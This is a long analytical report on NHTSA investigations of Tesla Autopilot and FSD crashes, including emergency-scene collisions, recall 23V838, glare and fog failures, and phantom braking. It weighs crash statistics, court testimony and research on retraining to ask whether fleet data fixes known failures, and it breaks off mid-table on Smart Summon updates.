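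All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla designed Autopilot for. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 250 metres of travel at 70 miles an hour.

In most of the crashes, the forward collision warning came on immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. At least in the crashes with a warning or braking, the car had detected something ahead but reacted too late. These figures don't show whether Autopilot had missed the vehicle until then or had detected it earlier and failed to respond.

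The drivers also reacted late. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All eleven cars detected hands on the steering wheel. Nine gave no attention alerts until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that final stretch on Autopilot. Most drivers were apparently meeting the system's requirements even though they were not ready to brake.

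The series ends in January 2022 because NHTSA published it that June, so it does not show whether such crashes continued. By October 2021, Tesla had released an update to detect emergency lights in the dark. Carrier Management (2021) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla that month why it had not issued a recall for the change. The Desert Center crash happened three months later, but NHTSA did not say whether that car had the update.

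Motorcycle crashes form a smaller group. In July 2022 Teslas struck and killed motorcyclists from behind at night on freeways in Riverside, California, and Draper, Utah. NHTSA investigated both as suspected Autopilot crashes. It has not published a separate count of motorcycle crashes, so there is no series comparable to the sixteen crashes at emergency scenes.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

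*Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Krisher, 2021) reported when the investigation opened that the government was concerned the system had trouble spotting parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA said from the start that it would examine both detection and driver monitoring. By June 2022 it had looked closely at 191 crashes of many kinds and set aside 85 because of other vehicles' actions or unclear evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver failed to intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. By the time NHTSA closed the case on 25 April 2024, the case's title had changed from "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" to "Autopilot System Driver Controls".

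By then the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, it used camera video, data logs and crash recorders. For the 510 from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
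|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Unclear, another vehicle's fault, unrelated or other | 180 | 234 | 414 | 15 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

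The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. They include the collisions at emergency scenes, but NHTSA did not publish how many involved emergency vehicles, crossing trucks or any other kind of obstacle. NHTSA based its main findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. These exclude the 75 crashes with the test version of FSD, so the analysis provides little evidence about FSD.

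For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first period, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in only eight.

Five seconds of warning is usually enough for a driver to stop. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 156 metres in that time, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. One of NHTSA's examples is a March 2023 crash in North Carolina, in which a 2022 Model Y at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. The agency concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the child or at least reduced the severity of the crash.

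NHTSA found crashes with "no or late evasive action attempted by the driver" across all Tesla hardware versions and crash circumstances. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), also reported the three main types of crash across all models and hardware versions. These findings do not show that the same perception error persisted through every upgrade. The defect NHTSA identified was a combination of weak checks on the driver and a system that encouraged drivers to trust it.

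NHTSA described the typical frontal crash as one in which the car meets something Autopilot cannot detect or respond to, and a disengaged driver does not react either. If such crashes occurred with every hardware version, every version sometimes failed to avoid an obstacle in its path, though the versions may have failed on different kinds of obstacle or at different rates.

### The recall and the crashes after it

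Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, including every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software remedy in five parts:

- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that steering and speed control switch off together and the driver notices
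- stricter attention requirements when a car off the highway approaches traffic lights or signs
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

None of the recall's five changes was meant to make the car better at detecting a truck or a fire engine, so the recall provides little evidence about whether retraining works. Even if frontal crashes had stopped afterwards, better driver supervision could have been the only cause.

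The crashes continued after Tesla began installing the recall remedy. On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and the agency later classified nine of them as frontal. Nine frontal crashes in about four and a half months would be two a month, compared with more than five a month in the year to August 2023. But the count was preliminary, and Tesla was still installing the remedy during those months, so the lower figure is not good evidence of improvement.

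NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, raised further doubts about the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found that the remedy made no difference to when driver warnings began. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the single-pull option themselves, and the testers could change the setting while driving. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

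NHTSA also asked about two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall, one meant to reduce crashes in which the car skids on water and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. It asked how much Tesla had expected each update to reduce crashes and how much each actually did. The answers would help show whether these targeted fixes worked, but the public has not seen them. Tesla first replied on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep the entire reply confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

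NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025. The recall query still appears to be open. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated list of the agency's cases, lists it as open, and no report of its closure had appeared by early December 2026.

Fatal crashes continue to appear in federal records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three US cases that November from partly redacted filings. These cases add to the death count, but we don't know what each car hit, so we can't classify them as crashes into stopped vehicles or crossing trucks.

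### Rising counts and falling rates

The number of crashes at emergency scenes doubled every year from 2018 to 2021, from one to two, four and eight. That looks like a worsening failure, but the number of cars and the miles they drove on Autopilot were growing too. The quantity that would show improvement is the rate:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven on Autopilot

Suppose, for illustration, that American Teslas drove 500 million miles on Autopilot in 2018. The table shows these crashes per billion miles if the mileage then grew by 50%, doubled or tripled each year.

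| Year | Crashes | Mileage grows 50% a year | Mileage doubles each year | Mileage triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The same fifteen crashes are therefore consistent with a crash rate that more than doubled, stayed the same or fell by 70%. The number of cars under NHTSA investigation rose from an estimated 765,000 in August 2021 to 2.03 million in December 2023, but this doesn't show which of these happened, because the later total covers more model years and neither figure measures how far the cars drove on Autopilot.

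The yearly counts are also very small. Under the Poisson model, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run yearly average is 0.03 to 5.6 crashes if one crash occurred in a year, and 3.5 to 15.8 if eight did. An investigator would need about 49 crashes before an update and 24 after it, over equal mileage, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the update had halved the crash rate. The emergency-scene series has too few crashes for that. The 211 frontal crashes would be enough, but only if the investigator also had mileage data and could sort the crashes by software version.

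### A change in what NHTSA heard about

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order that required manufacturers to report crashes involving driver assistance. Before that, it had learned of crashes more through complaints, news reports, its own investigations and letters to manufacturers.

Without the standing order and NHTSA's April 2021 letter to Tesla, at least three of the sixteen crashes in the emergency-scene series might be missing from the list. NHTSA learned of the November 2020 crash in Texas through the order, 16 months after the crash, and learned of the Belmont and Mount Pleasant crashes only because of the letter. Similar crashes from 2018 and 2019 may still be missing.

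Better reporting alone can make the recorded number of crashes rise. If 20 crashes happened every year and NHTSA heard of 40% of them before the order and 80% after it, its count would double from eight to 16.

The agency's larger analysis has the same difficulty. It reviewed about eight crashes a month in the first period and about 41 a month in the second, which drew on reports made under the order. Frontal crashes rose much less, from about 2.6 a month to 5.4.

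The number of crashes in which the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance can roughly substitute for the missing mileage, because it depends on how much people use Autopilot but not on whether Autopilot recognises a truck. This assumes that such crashes happen at a constant rate per Autopilot mile. There were 2.6 frontal crashes for each crash of this kind in the first period and 1.2 in the second. By this measure, the frontal crash rate fell by about 53%, with a 95% range of 25% to 71%.

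The fall in the frontal share is the best sign of improvement in NHTSA's public figures, and it fits the weak claim that a fleet narrows the gaps. But it could reflect how the agency gathered cases. None of the crashes after accidental switch-offs was fatal, whereas 13 of the frontal crashes were. If crashes after switch-offs are generally milder, fuller reporting after 2021 would have added proportionally more of them and lowered the frontal share. Closer monitoring of drivers could also have reduced frontal crashes without any improvement in perception. The problem also persisted, with 68 frontal crashes in the second period.

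### The missing denominator

A proper test would need at least the miles driven on Autopilot for each hardware and software version, broken down by road type and by day or night, because a fire engine is more likely to block a lane on some roads than on others. If a growing share of Autopilot miles were driven in daylight on quiet highways, the average crash rate would fall even without any change to the software.

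NHTSA requested part of this in its May 2024 letter. It asked for mileage by model, model year and hardware version, with and without Autopilot in use, monthly from January 2021 to the recall and weekly after that. It also asked which software was installed in each car when it crashed. With this data the agency could calculate crash rates for each hardware version, though it did not ask for mileage by type of road.

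Tesla sought confidentiality for its whole first reply, as it had for its response to PE21-020 in October 2021, so NHTSA may know much more about the trend than outsiders do. The crash reports required by NHTSA's standing order don't show the public the trend, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to require it in a letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of the crashes it reports under the order.

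Tesla publishes overall crash rates, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device fired. These rates account for distance driven, but they combine every kind of crash, so the average could improve while a failure with crossing trucks persisted. Gaps in the cars' automatic crash reporting add uncertainty.

According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before hitting a parked truck, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not. A comparison across years must use one definition.

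For perception, encounters would be a better denominator than miles. The useful figure is how often Autopilot failed to slow down in time when it approached a stopped vehicle in its lane, including the times when the driver braked instead. This separates the software's performance from the driver's. If Autopilot failed in 100 of 10,000 encounters in a year and the driver prevented a crash in 98 of those 100, the crash record would show only two failures. Better driver monitoring could cut the two to one while the software still failed 100 times.

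Tesla is in the best position to count these encounters, since its cars can record when the driver brakes and upload the video. The count would still miss some cases, because a car may not register an encounter with a vehicle it never detected. Reviewing a random sample of highway video would help estimate how many were missed. Tesla could then compare failures per 10,000 encounters across software versions without waiting for enough crashes to accumulate.

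## Why a known failure can persist when examples are available

Tesla's cars encountered crossing trucks every day between the fatal crashes at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, so a lack of recordings probably does not explain the second crash. More recordings help only if the maker wants the software to handle the case and the cameras capture enough of the scene. The retrained network must also run on the car's computer and not get worse at other tasks.

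### Crossing traffic was outside Autopilot's design

Tesla engineers testified in a lawsuit brought by the family of Jeremy Banner, the driver who died at Delray Beach. In 2021, Chris Payne testified that the company knew Autopilot might meet cross traffic, but that the system "at the time was not designed to detect that". Another engineer, Nicklas Gustafsson, gave a similar account. *Engineers*, a Bloomberg article republished by Government Technology, reported that according to several engineers, Tesla made no changes for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes.

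Tesla had described a related limit during NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash. It said it had designed its automatic emergency braking for slow, braking and stopped vehicles facing roughly the same way as the car. When NHTSA asked for any tests with crossing traffic, Tesla mentioned only front-to-rear collisions in the unredacted part of its reply, and it had validated the braking for those.

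A decision like this prevents fleet data from fixing the failure. Training makes a network match its labels, and planning software brakes for the situations its designers had in mind. If neither the labels nor the planning design covered the side of a trailer, no number of recorded crossing trucks would have made the car brake for one. The Delray Beach crash is therefore weak evidence that retraining fails, because by the engineers' account Tesla had not tried to solve the problem. The testimony isn't enough to interpret the 2023 Warrenton crash. FSD has to detect crossing vehicles to get through an intersection, so Tesla must have trained some networks on them by then, but it is unclear whether Autopilot braked for what those networks detected.

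In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, called Banner's crash "eerily similar" to the one at Williston. He wrote that one could reasonably conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He allowed the family to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not modified the technology despite knowing the risk. Two of his other reasons were that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to highways without cross traffic and that it could have monitored drivers with a camera instead of through the steering wheel, changes that need no training clips.

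A Florida appeals court reversed this decision in February 2025. Kuntz (2025) explained for the court in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that the state allows punitive damages only for negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter. The judges found that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. They added that Tesla was not to blame for lacking technology that nobody had built yet and that the company had never promised.

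The appeal concerned only punitive damages. Tesla settled the case in 2025, the same week the Miami trial over the Benavides crash began, according to *Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial*. No jury decided whether leaving out cross traffic had made Autopilot defective.

Tesla argued that Banner was responsible for watching the road. Before using the steering feature for the first time, he had to accept a message saying that Tesla had designed it for highways with a central divider and "no cross-traffic". The manual warned that the cruise control could not detect every object, especially above 50 miles an hour. Banner had set it to 69, 14 over the speed limit, and the car registered no input from him in the last eight seconds before the crash. The truck driver had allegedly run a stop sign. These facts bear on who was to blame, but Autopilot stayed on until the impact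 and never braked.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla has tried to fix FSD's problems in poor visibility, with limited success so far. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which cars with FSD on had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million cars.

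When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could not see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system. By 18 March 2026, the agency had linked nine crashes to failures of this system. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

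NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day, seven months after the crash. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of them if it had been installed. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable estimate, so the true share of such crashes that the update could affect may be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

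In the summary that opened the new case, NHTSA raised concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

Rarity does not explain these failures well. Low sun occurs daily, and a fleet that drives 29 million miles a day with FSD on must record a great deal of it. A stopped car hidden by glare is less common, but the detection system has to recognise the glare itself, which is common.

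### What more recordings of glare can teach

In strong glare, the brightest part of an image may reach the highest value the camera can record, so a white van and the sky behind it produce the same numbers. Suppose that Tesla has 1,000 recordings that look identical in the part that matters, and that ten of them contain a stopped vehicle. A network can learn only that the chance of a vehicle is 1%. It can brake hard in all 1,000 cases, 990 of them unnecessarily, or brake in none and hit ten vehicles. With a million such recordings, it would estimate the 1% more precisely but face the same choice. Statisticians call the error that remains even after perfect training the Bayes error.

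Fog hides objects more gradually. The contrast between a dark object and the fog behind it falls with distance d:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, and β is larger in denser fog. One common definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 2% of C₀. If visibility is 100 metres, only 1% of the contrast is left at 117 metres, which is about the distance an attentive driver needs to stop from 70 miles an hour. Stopping from 30 miles an hour takes about 33 metres, where more than a quarter of the contrast remains, so slowing down helps far more in this fog than a better-trained network could.

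Fleet data can still help the software learn to recognise when the cameras cannot see enough. The car can then slow down and alert the driver, even if the network cannot identify what is behind the glare. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's software fails at this task. Suitable images are plentiful, but labels are harder to obtain because somebody has to determine what the cameras missed. Later frames can reveal a vehicle that glare had hidden, and so can the driver's braking.

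We don't know how many of the nine crashes were beyond the cameras' limit. A better network might have found the vehicle in the same images. Tesla could check by giving the recordings to human reviewers and to one of its large offline networks. If neither finds the vehicle, training on more images from the same cameras is unlikely to help.

### Radar and photon counting

Radar can detect what cameras miss because radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes private messages in which Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar had become a source of noise that made the combined system less safe. Electrek counters that suitable radars were already available, and reports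 that some Tesla engineers had urged him to keep radar.

Musk's objection has some merit, since a false radar reading can make a car brake for nothing. Radar is also not sufficient, since the Delray Beach car had it and still drove under the trailer. It should help most with failures where the cameras detect almost nothing.

In Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk also compares the system to a person, with cameras for eyes and a neural network for a brain, and so with "the same strengths and weaknesses". People crash in glare and fog, but they can also lower a sun visor or slow down. The comparison therefore supports using cameras alone only if the software recognises poor visibility at least as well as a careful driver does.

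Tesla's preferred solution is to get more information from the cameras. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives brightness readings more directly from the sensor, before software turns them into an ordinary picture. A network could learn to tell the van from the sky if their readings still differ at that stage, but not if both have reached the sensor's maximum.

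This changes what the network receives, and more clips in the old format would not replace it. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting in July 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret, including data the method captured in low visibility. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much glare the method removes.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

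On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The one that drew the most attention asks for the messages, tests and data behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had supplied earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of cases that radar catches and cameras miss. That is possible, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains.

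NHTSA also asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data sets for two versions of its visibility software, and when it had expanded those data sets. It requested the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and the thresholds in use. With these figures, the agency could see whether misses fell when Tesla added examples. If they did not, the cause is probably something other than a shortage of examples, such as the cameras, the labels or the threshold.

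A more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms, so NHTSA asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and asked whether any of them caused more missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. If drivers notice the new alert less often, better detection may not prevent more crashes.

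The letter also quotes a post on X in which Tesla said that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare". NHTSA asked whether this claim was accurate and consistent with what the system had demonstrated in testing or use.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September at the company's request, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The answers about training data were still due on 12 August. In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, and no report of a recall or of the postponed answers had appeared.

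### Gaps in Tesla's own crash records

Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation. The same limits would affect the data engine. If nobody has labelled a crash as a glare crash, an engineer who searches for glare crashes will not find it, even if Tesla already has the video.

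Some of these gaps go back to Autopilot's first years. According to the news aggregator Particle's *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, Tesla software engineer Akshay Phatak conceded at the Miami trial that the company had kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, nearly two years after the Williston crash.

By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A late report does not prove that Tesla's engineers learned of the crash late. In the fatal glare case, however, work on the update began only after the report, so seven months of fleet driving had contributed nothing to that fix.

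### How retraining can undo earlier learning

Even good clips with correct labels can make a network worse at something else. All of a network's abilities depend on the same connections, so a change that helps with one kind of scene can harm another. For a small training step, the effect on the error in older cases is roughly:

change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the step size, and g_old and g_new are the gradients for the old and new examples. Their dot product measures how much they point in the same direction. If it is positive, training on the new examples also reduces the old error, and if it is negative, the old error rises. Researchers call a large rise of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

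*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what general models of images and text forget when developers fine-tune them for driving, which means training them further on driving data. It examined whether the fine-tuned models still noticed the unusual objects that the general models could recognise.

They first gave each element of a scene, such as a police officer or a flock of geese, a rarity score:

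r = log[(N + α) / (n + α)]

N is the number of images in the collection, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The researchers added up the scores in each image, corrected for images that contain many objects, and reviewed about 2,500 of the rarest images by hand to select 1,000 for testing. Each model had to describe the noteworthy objects in these images. It received one point for each object it perceived clearly and half a point for each it perceived vaguely. Retention is a fine-tuned model's average score divided by the average score of the general model it came from.

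Retention ranged from 30% to 74% among the nine published driving models for which the researchers could calculate it. The loss was not visible in average driving ability. RecogDrive-8B, which had the highest retention, improved from 42.4 to 45.5 on questions about traffic and driving decisions, but its score for noticing rare objects fell from 55.2 to 41.3. In one example, it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised.

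Mao and colleagues also compared several ways of training the same small model on their own set of 180,000 driving scenes.

| Training method | Rare objects noticed (out of 100) | Driving questions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No driving training | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| Adjust all connections | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| Keep the original connections and train one small add-on | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Keep the original connections and choose among several add-ons for each scene | 29.0 | 41.0 |

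The researchers' method, which chooses among several add-ons, gave the best driving score and the least forgetting, but it still lost about a fifth of the original ability to detect rare objects.

The researchers also conclude that varied training data is decisive in reducing forgetting, but their evidence is mixed. The two RecogDrive models, trained on 13 data sets, retained 71% and 74%, while four models each trained on a single narrow data set retained between 32% and 54%. But the model with the lowest retention was trained on three data sets, and the models differ in size and design. With the same starting model and method, switching to the researchers' more varied data raised retention only from 76% to 79%.

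The test may overstate how much the models' perception declined, because it relies on their written answers. A model trained to give short answers about driving may mention fewer objects even if it still represents them internally. Tesla's networks also differ from these models, and Tesla can keep old clips in the training set so that the old cases continue to influence training. The study shows that forgetting can be severe when developers adapt a general model, but it does not measure how often forgetting occurs in Tesla's software.

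### Regressions that are hard to notice

Software engineers use the word "regression" for something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one. A network's average performance can improve even when retraining causes many regressions. For example, if the old network fails in 1,000 of 10,000 test scenes, and retraining fixes 300 of these but breaks 100 others, the new network fails in 800. The error rate has fallen by a fifth, even though 100 of the remaining failures are new. A driver who has learned to trust the car in one of those 100 scenes may now be less prepared to brake.

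Road testing is a slow way to find regressions. On the April 2025 earnings call, Elluswamy said that Tesla's test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, "so you can't easily know whether you're improving or regressing". According to NHTSA, Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance for its visibility software, and the agency has asked how Tesla defines the term.

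At the rate assumed earlier, customers with FSD on would encounter a fire engine across the lane at night 106 times a year. If an update raised the share of these encounters that end in failure from a quarter to a half, Tesla would need about 58 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. Collecting them would take more than six months per version, and Tesla may well have released another update by then.

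Replaying recorded scenes is much faster than waiting for cars to encounter similar ones on the road, because engineers can test each new version on the same recordings of fire engines the day it is ready. More fleet data helps by enlarging the test set. Replay cannot reveal a regression in a case nobody has recorded, and for the clips Tesla does have, engineers must decide which failures justify holding back a release.

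### The computers in older cars

A network can also be too small to learn everything its training data contain. Researchers often extend the power law for data with a term for network size and a floor:

error = E₀ + c·P^(−d) + a·N^(−b)

P is the number of adjustable connections, N is the amount of data, and E₀ is the error that remains with unlimited amounts of both, for instance because the cameras recorded too little. Suppose E₀ is 1%, the network-size term adds 2% and the data term adds 3%, for a total error of 6%. With b = 0.3, ten times as much data halves the data term and reduces the total to 4.5%. Unlimited data would still leave an error of 3%.

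The car's computer limits P because it has to process the images as they arrive. At 30 images a second from each camera, it has about 33 milliseconds for each set. A network that takes 100 milliseconds would fall behind, and a car going 70 miles an hour travels about three metres in those 100 milliseconds. Tesla can train a large network on its own computers and then train a smaller one to imitate it, which usually recovers part of the larger network's benefit. In the Nvidia experiments by Naumann and colleagues, the larger of two networks gained more from additional data, so cars whose older computers can run only smaller networks may benefit less from the same clips.

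In April 2026, Musk admitted that Hardware 3 cars cannot drive unsupervised. That fits this explanation, though those cars also have older cameras. EA26002 covers cars from model year 2016 onwards. In July, NHTSA asked which hardware versions use photon counting, which could use it, and how its performance differs between them. The answers should show whether the older cars can get a fix for glare.

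Tesla has discussed one way to use limited computing power more efficiently. On the earnings call, Musk said that separate network settings for particular regions, such as those with heavy snow, looked increasingly useful. Elluswamy compared this to a mixture of experts, in which a large network uses only the relevant parts for each task. Regional settings could help with snow in Boston, but they are less suited to hazards that occur in every region, such as a fire engine blocking a lane.

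### Telling the causes apart

The car may also detect an object without acting on it. In the Benavides crash, according to Particle, Autopilot detected the parked vehicle but gave no warning and did not brake. An investigator with a recording of a crash can test for most of these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the software version, the size of the network or the sensor data it receives.

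| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker left the case out of the design | Design documents or testimony; failures even in clear, simple examples | Not until the maker changes the design |
| The sensors record too little | People and large offline networks also miss the object in the recording, while another sensor detects it | Not with seeing the object, but possibly with recognising poor visibility |
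| The maker does not find or correctly label the cases | Known crashes are missing from its searches, or have wrong labels | Only with better triggers, records and labels |
| The car detects the object but does not respond | Logs show the object well before impact, while the planned path stays the same | Examples of the right response may help, but more object labels will not |
| The alarm threshold is too high | Misses fall sharply at a lower threshold, while false alarms rise | Yes, if the network learns to separate real hazards from false ones |
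| Retraining has damaged an older ability | The previous version handles the same recording correctly | Yes, if old examples stay in the training set; new clips alone may make it worse |
| The network is too small for the task | A larger network with the same training data succeeds | Only a little, unless the car gets a faster computer or the network becomes more efficient |
| The training set has too few examples | Errors in new scenes fall as similar clips are added | Yes |

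## What happened when developers set out to fix one failure

Public files cover several attempts, each to fix one known failure, from the first reports to months or years after the software changed. Complaints that Teslas braked for no reason nearly stopped within about four years. Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed a fix. Tesla updated Smart Summon, a feature that drives a car to its owner across a parking lot, after a series of minor collisions, but the public summary of that case doesn't include the number of collisions after the update.

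### Unexpected braking in Teslas

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 after owners reported sudden braking on empty roads, widely known as phantom braking, while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case that June, a car typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and kept driving. The agency identified no collisions.

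Complaints began to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla started building cars without radar, and NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's own data matched that change. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at the braking. The table's figure for February 2022 to the end of 2023 is the total of 1,182 minus the counts for the other periods, which assumes that NHTSA's yearly counts refer to the same kind of complaint.

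| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2021 | 99 | not known |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 140 |
| 17 February 2022 to the end of 2023 | 801 | 36 |
| 2024 | 45 | 4 |
| 2025 | 19 | 1.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

Most complaints came after Tesla began its fix. NHTSA had 314 when it opened the case, around the time of the first update, and received another 868 afterwards. Some of those will have arrived before the March update or described earlier events. The file doesn't show how the 801 complaints were spread over nearly two years, so we can't tell whether the rate dropped soon after the updates or declined slowly as Tesla released more software.

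NHTSA noted that the complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so part of the later fall in complaints may reflect fading attention. Some owners will also have got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. The investigation covered only the 2021 and 2022 model years of the Model 3 and Model Y, about 695,000 cars, so the low counts for 2025 and 2026 don't include complaints about newer cars. But a fixed group of cars makes the trend easier to interpret than the trend in crashes at emergency scenes, where the number of cars kept growing. A real improvement is the most likely explanation for most of a fall this large.

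NHTSA's file does not show that fleet data produced the improvement. The file records only that the updates targeted parts of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration. Tesla may have retrained its networks on recordings of shadows, or it may have made the software require stronger evidence before braking. Requiring stronger evidence would also reduce complaints, but it would risk braking too late for some real obstacles. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the number of missed obstacles before and after each update.

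Still, this failure suits the data engine unusually well, so if retraining on fleet recordings works for any failure, it should work for this one. A simple trigger can record each time the car brakes and the driver immediately accelerates, and the next few seconds of video show that the lane was empty. Examples were also plentiful. NHTSA lists 25,731 reports from Tesla's own records, about 22 times as many as the agency received directly.

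### Six updates to Smart Summon

In January 2025 NHTSA opened PE24033, an investigation into about 2.6 million Teslas with Actually Smart Summon, which the owner starts from a phone while remaining responsible for stopping the car. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, nearly all with minor damage and none with injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The owner often could not see all around the car in the app.

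| Released | Updates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Two | Added a check for blocked cameras and improved how the car detects them |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Two | Tightened the visibility checks, so that the car overlooks fewer cameras blocked by snow or condensation |
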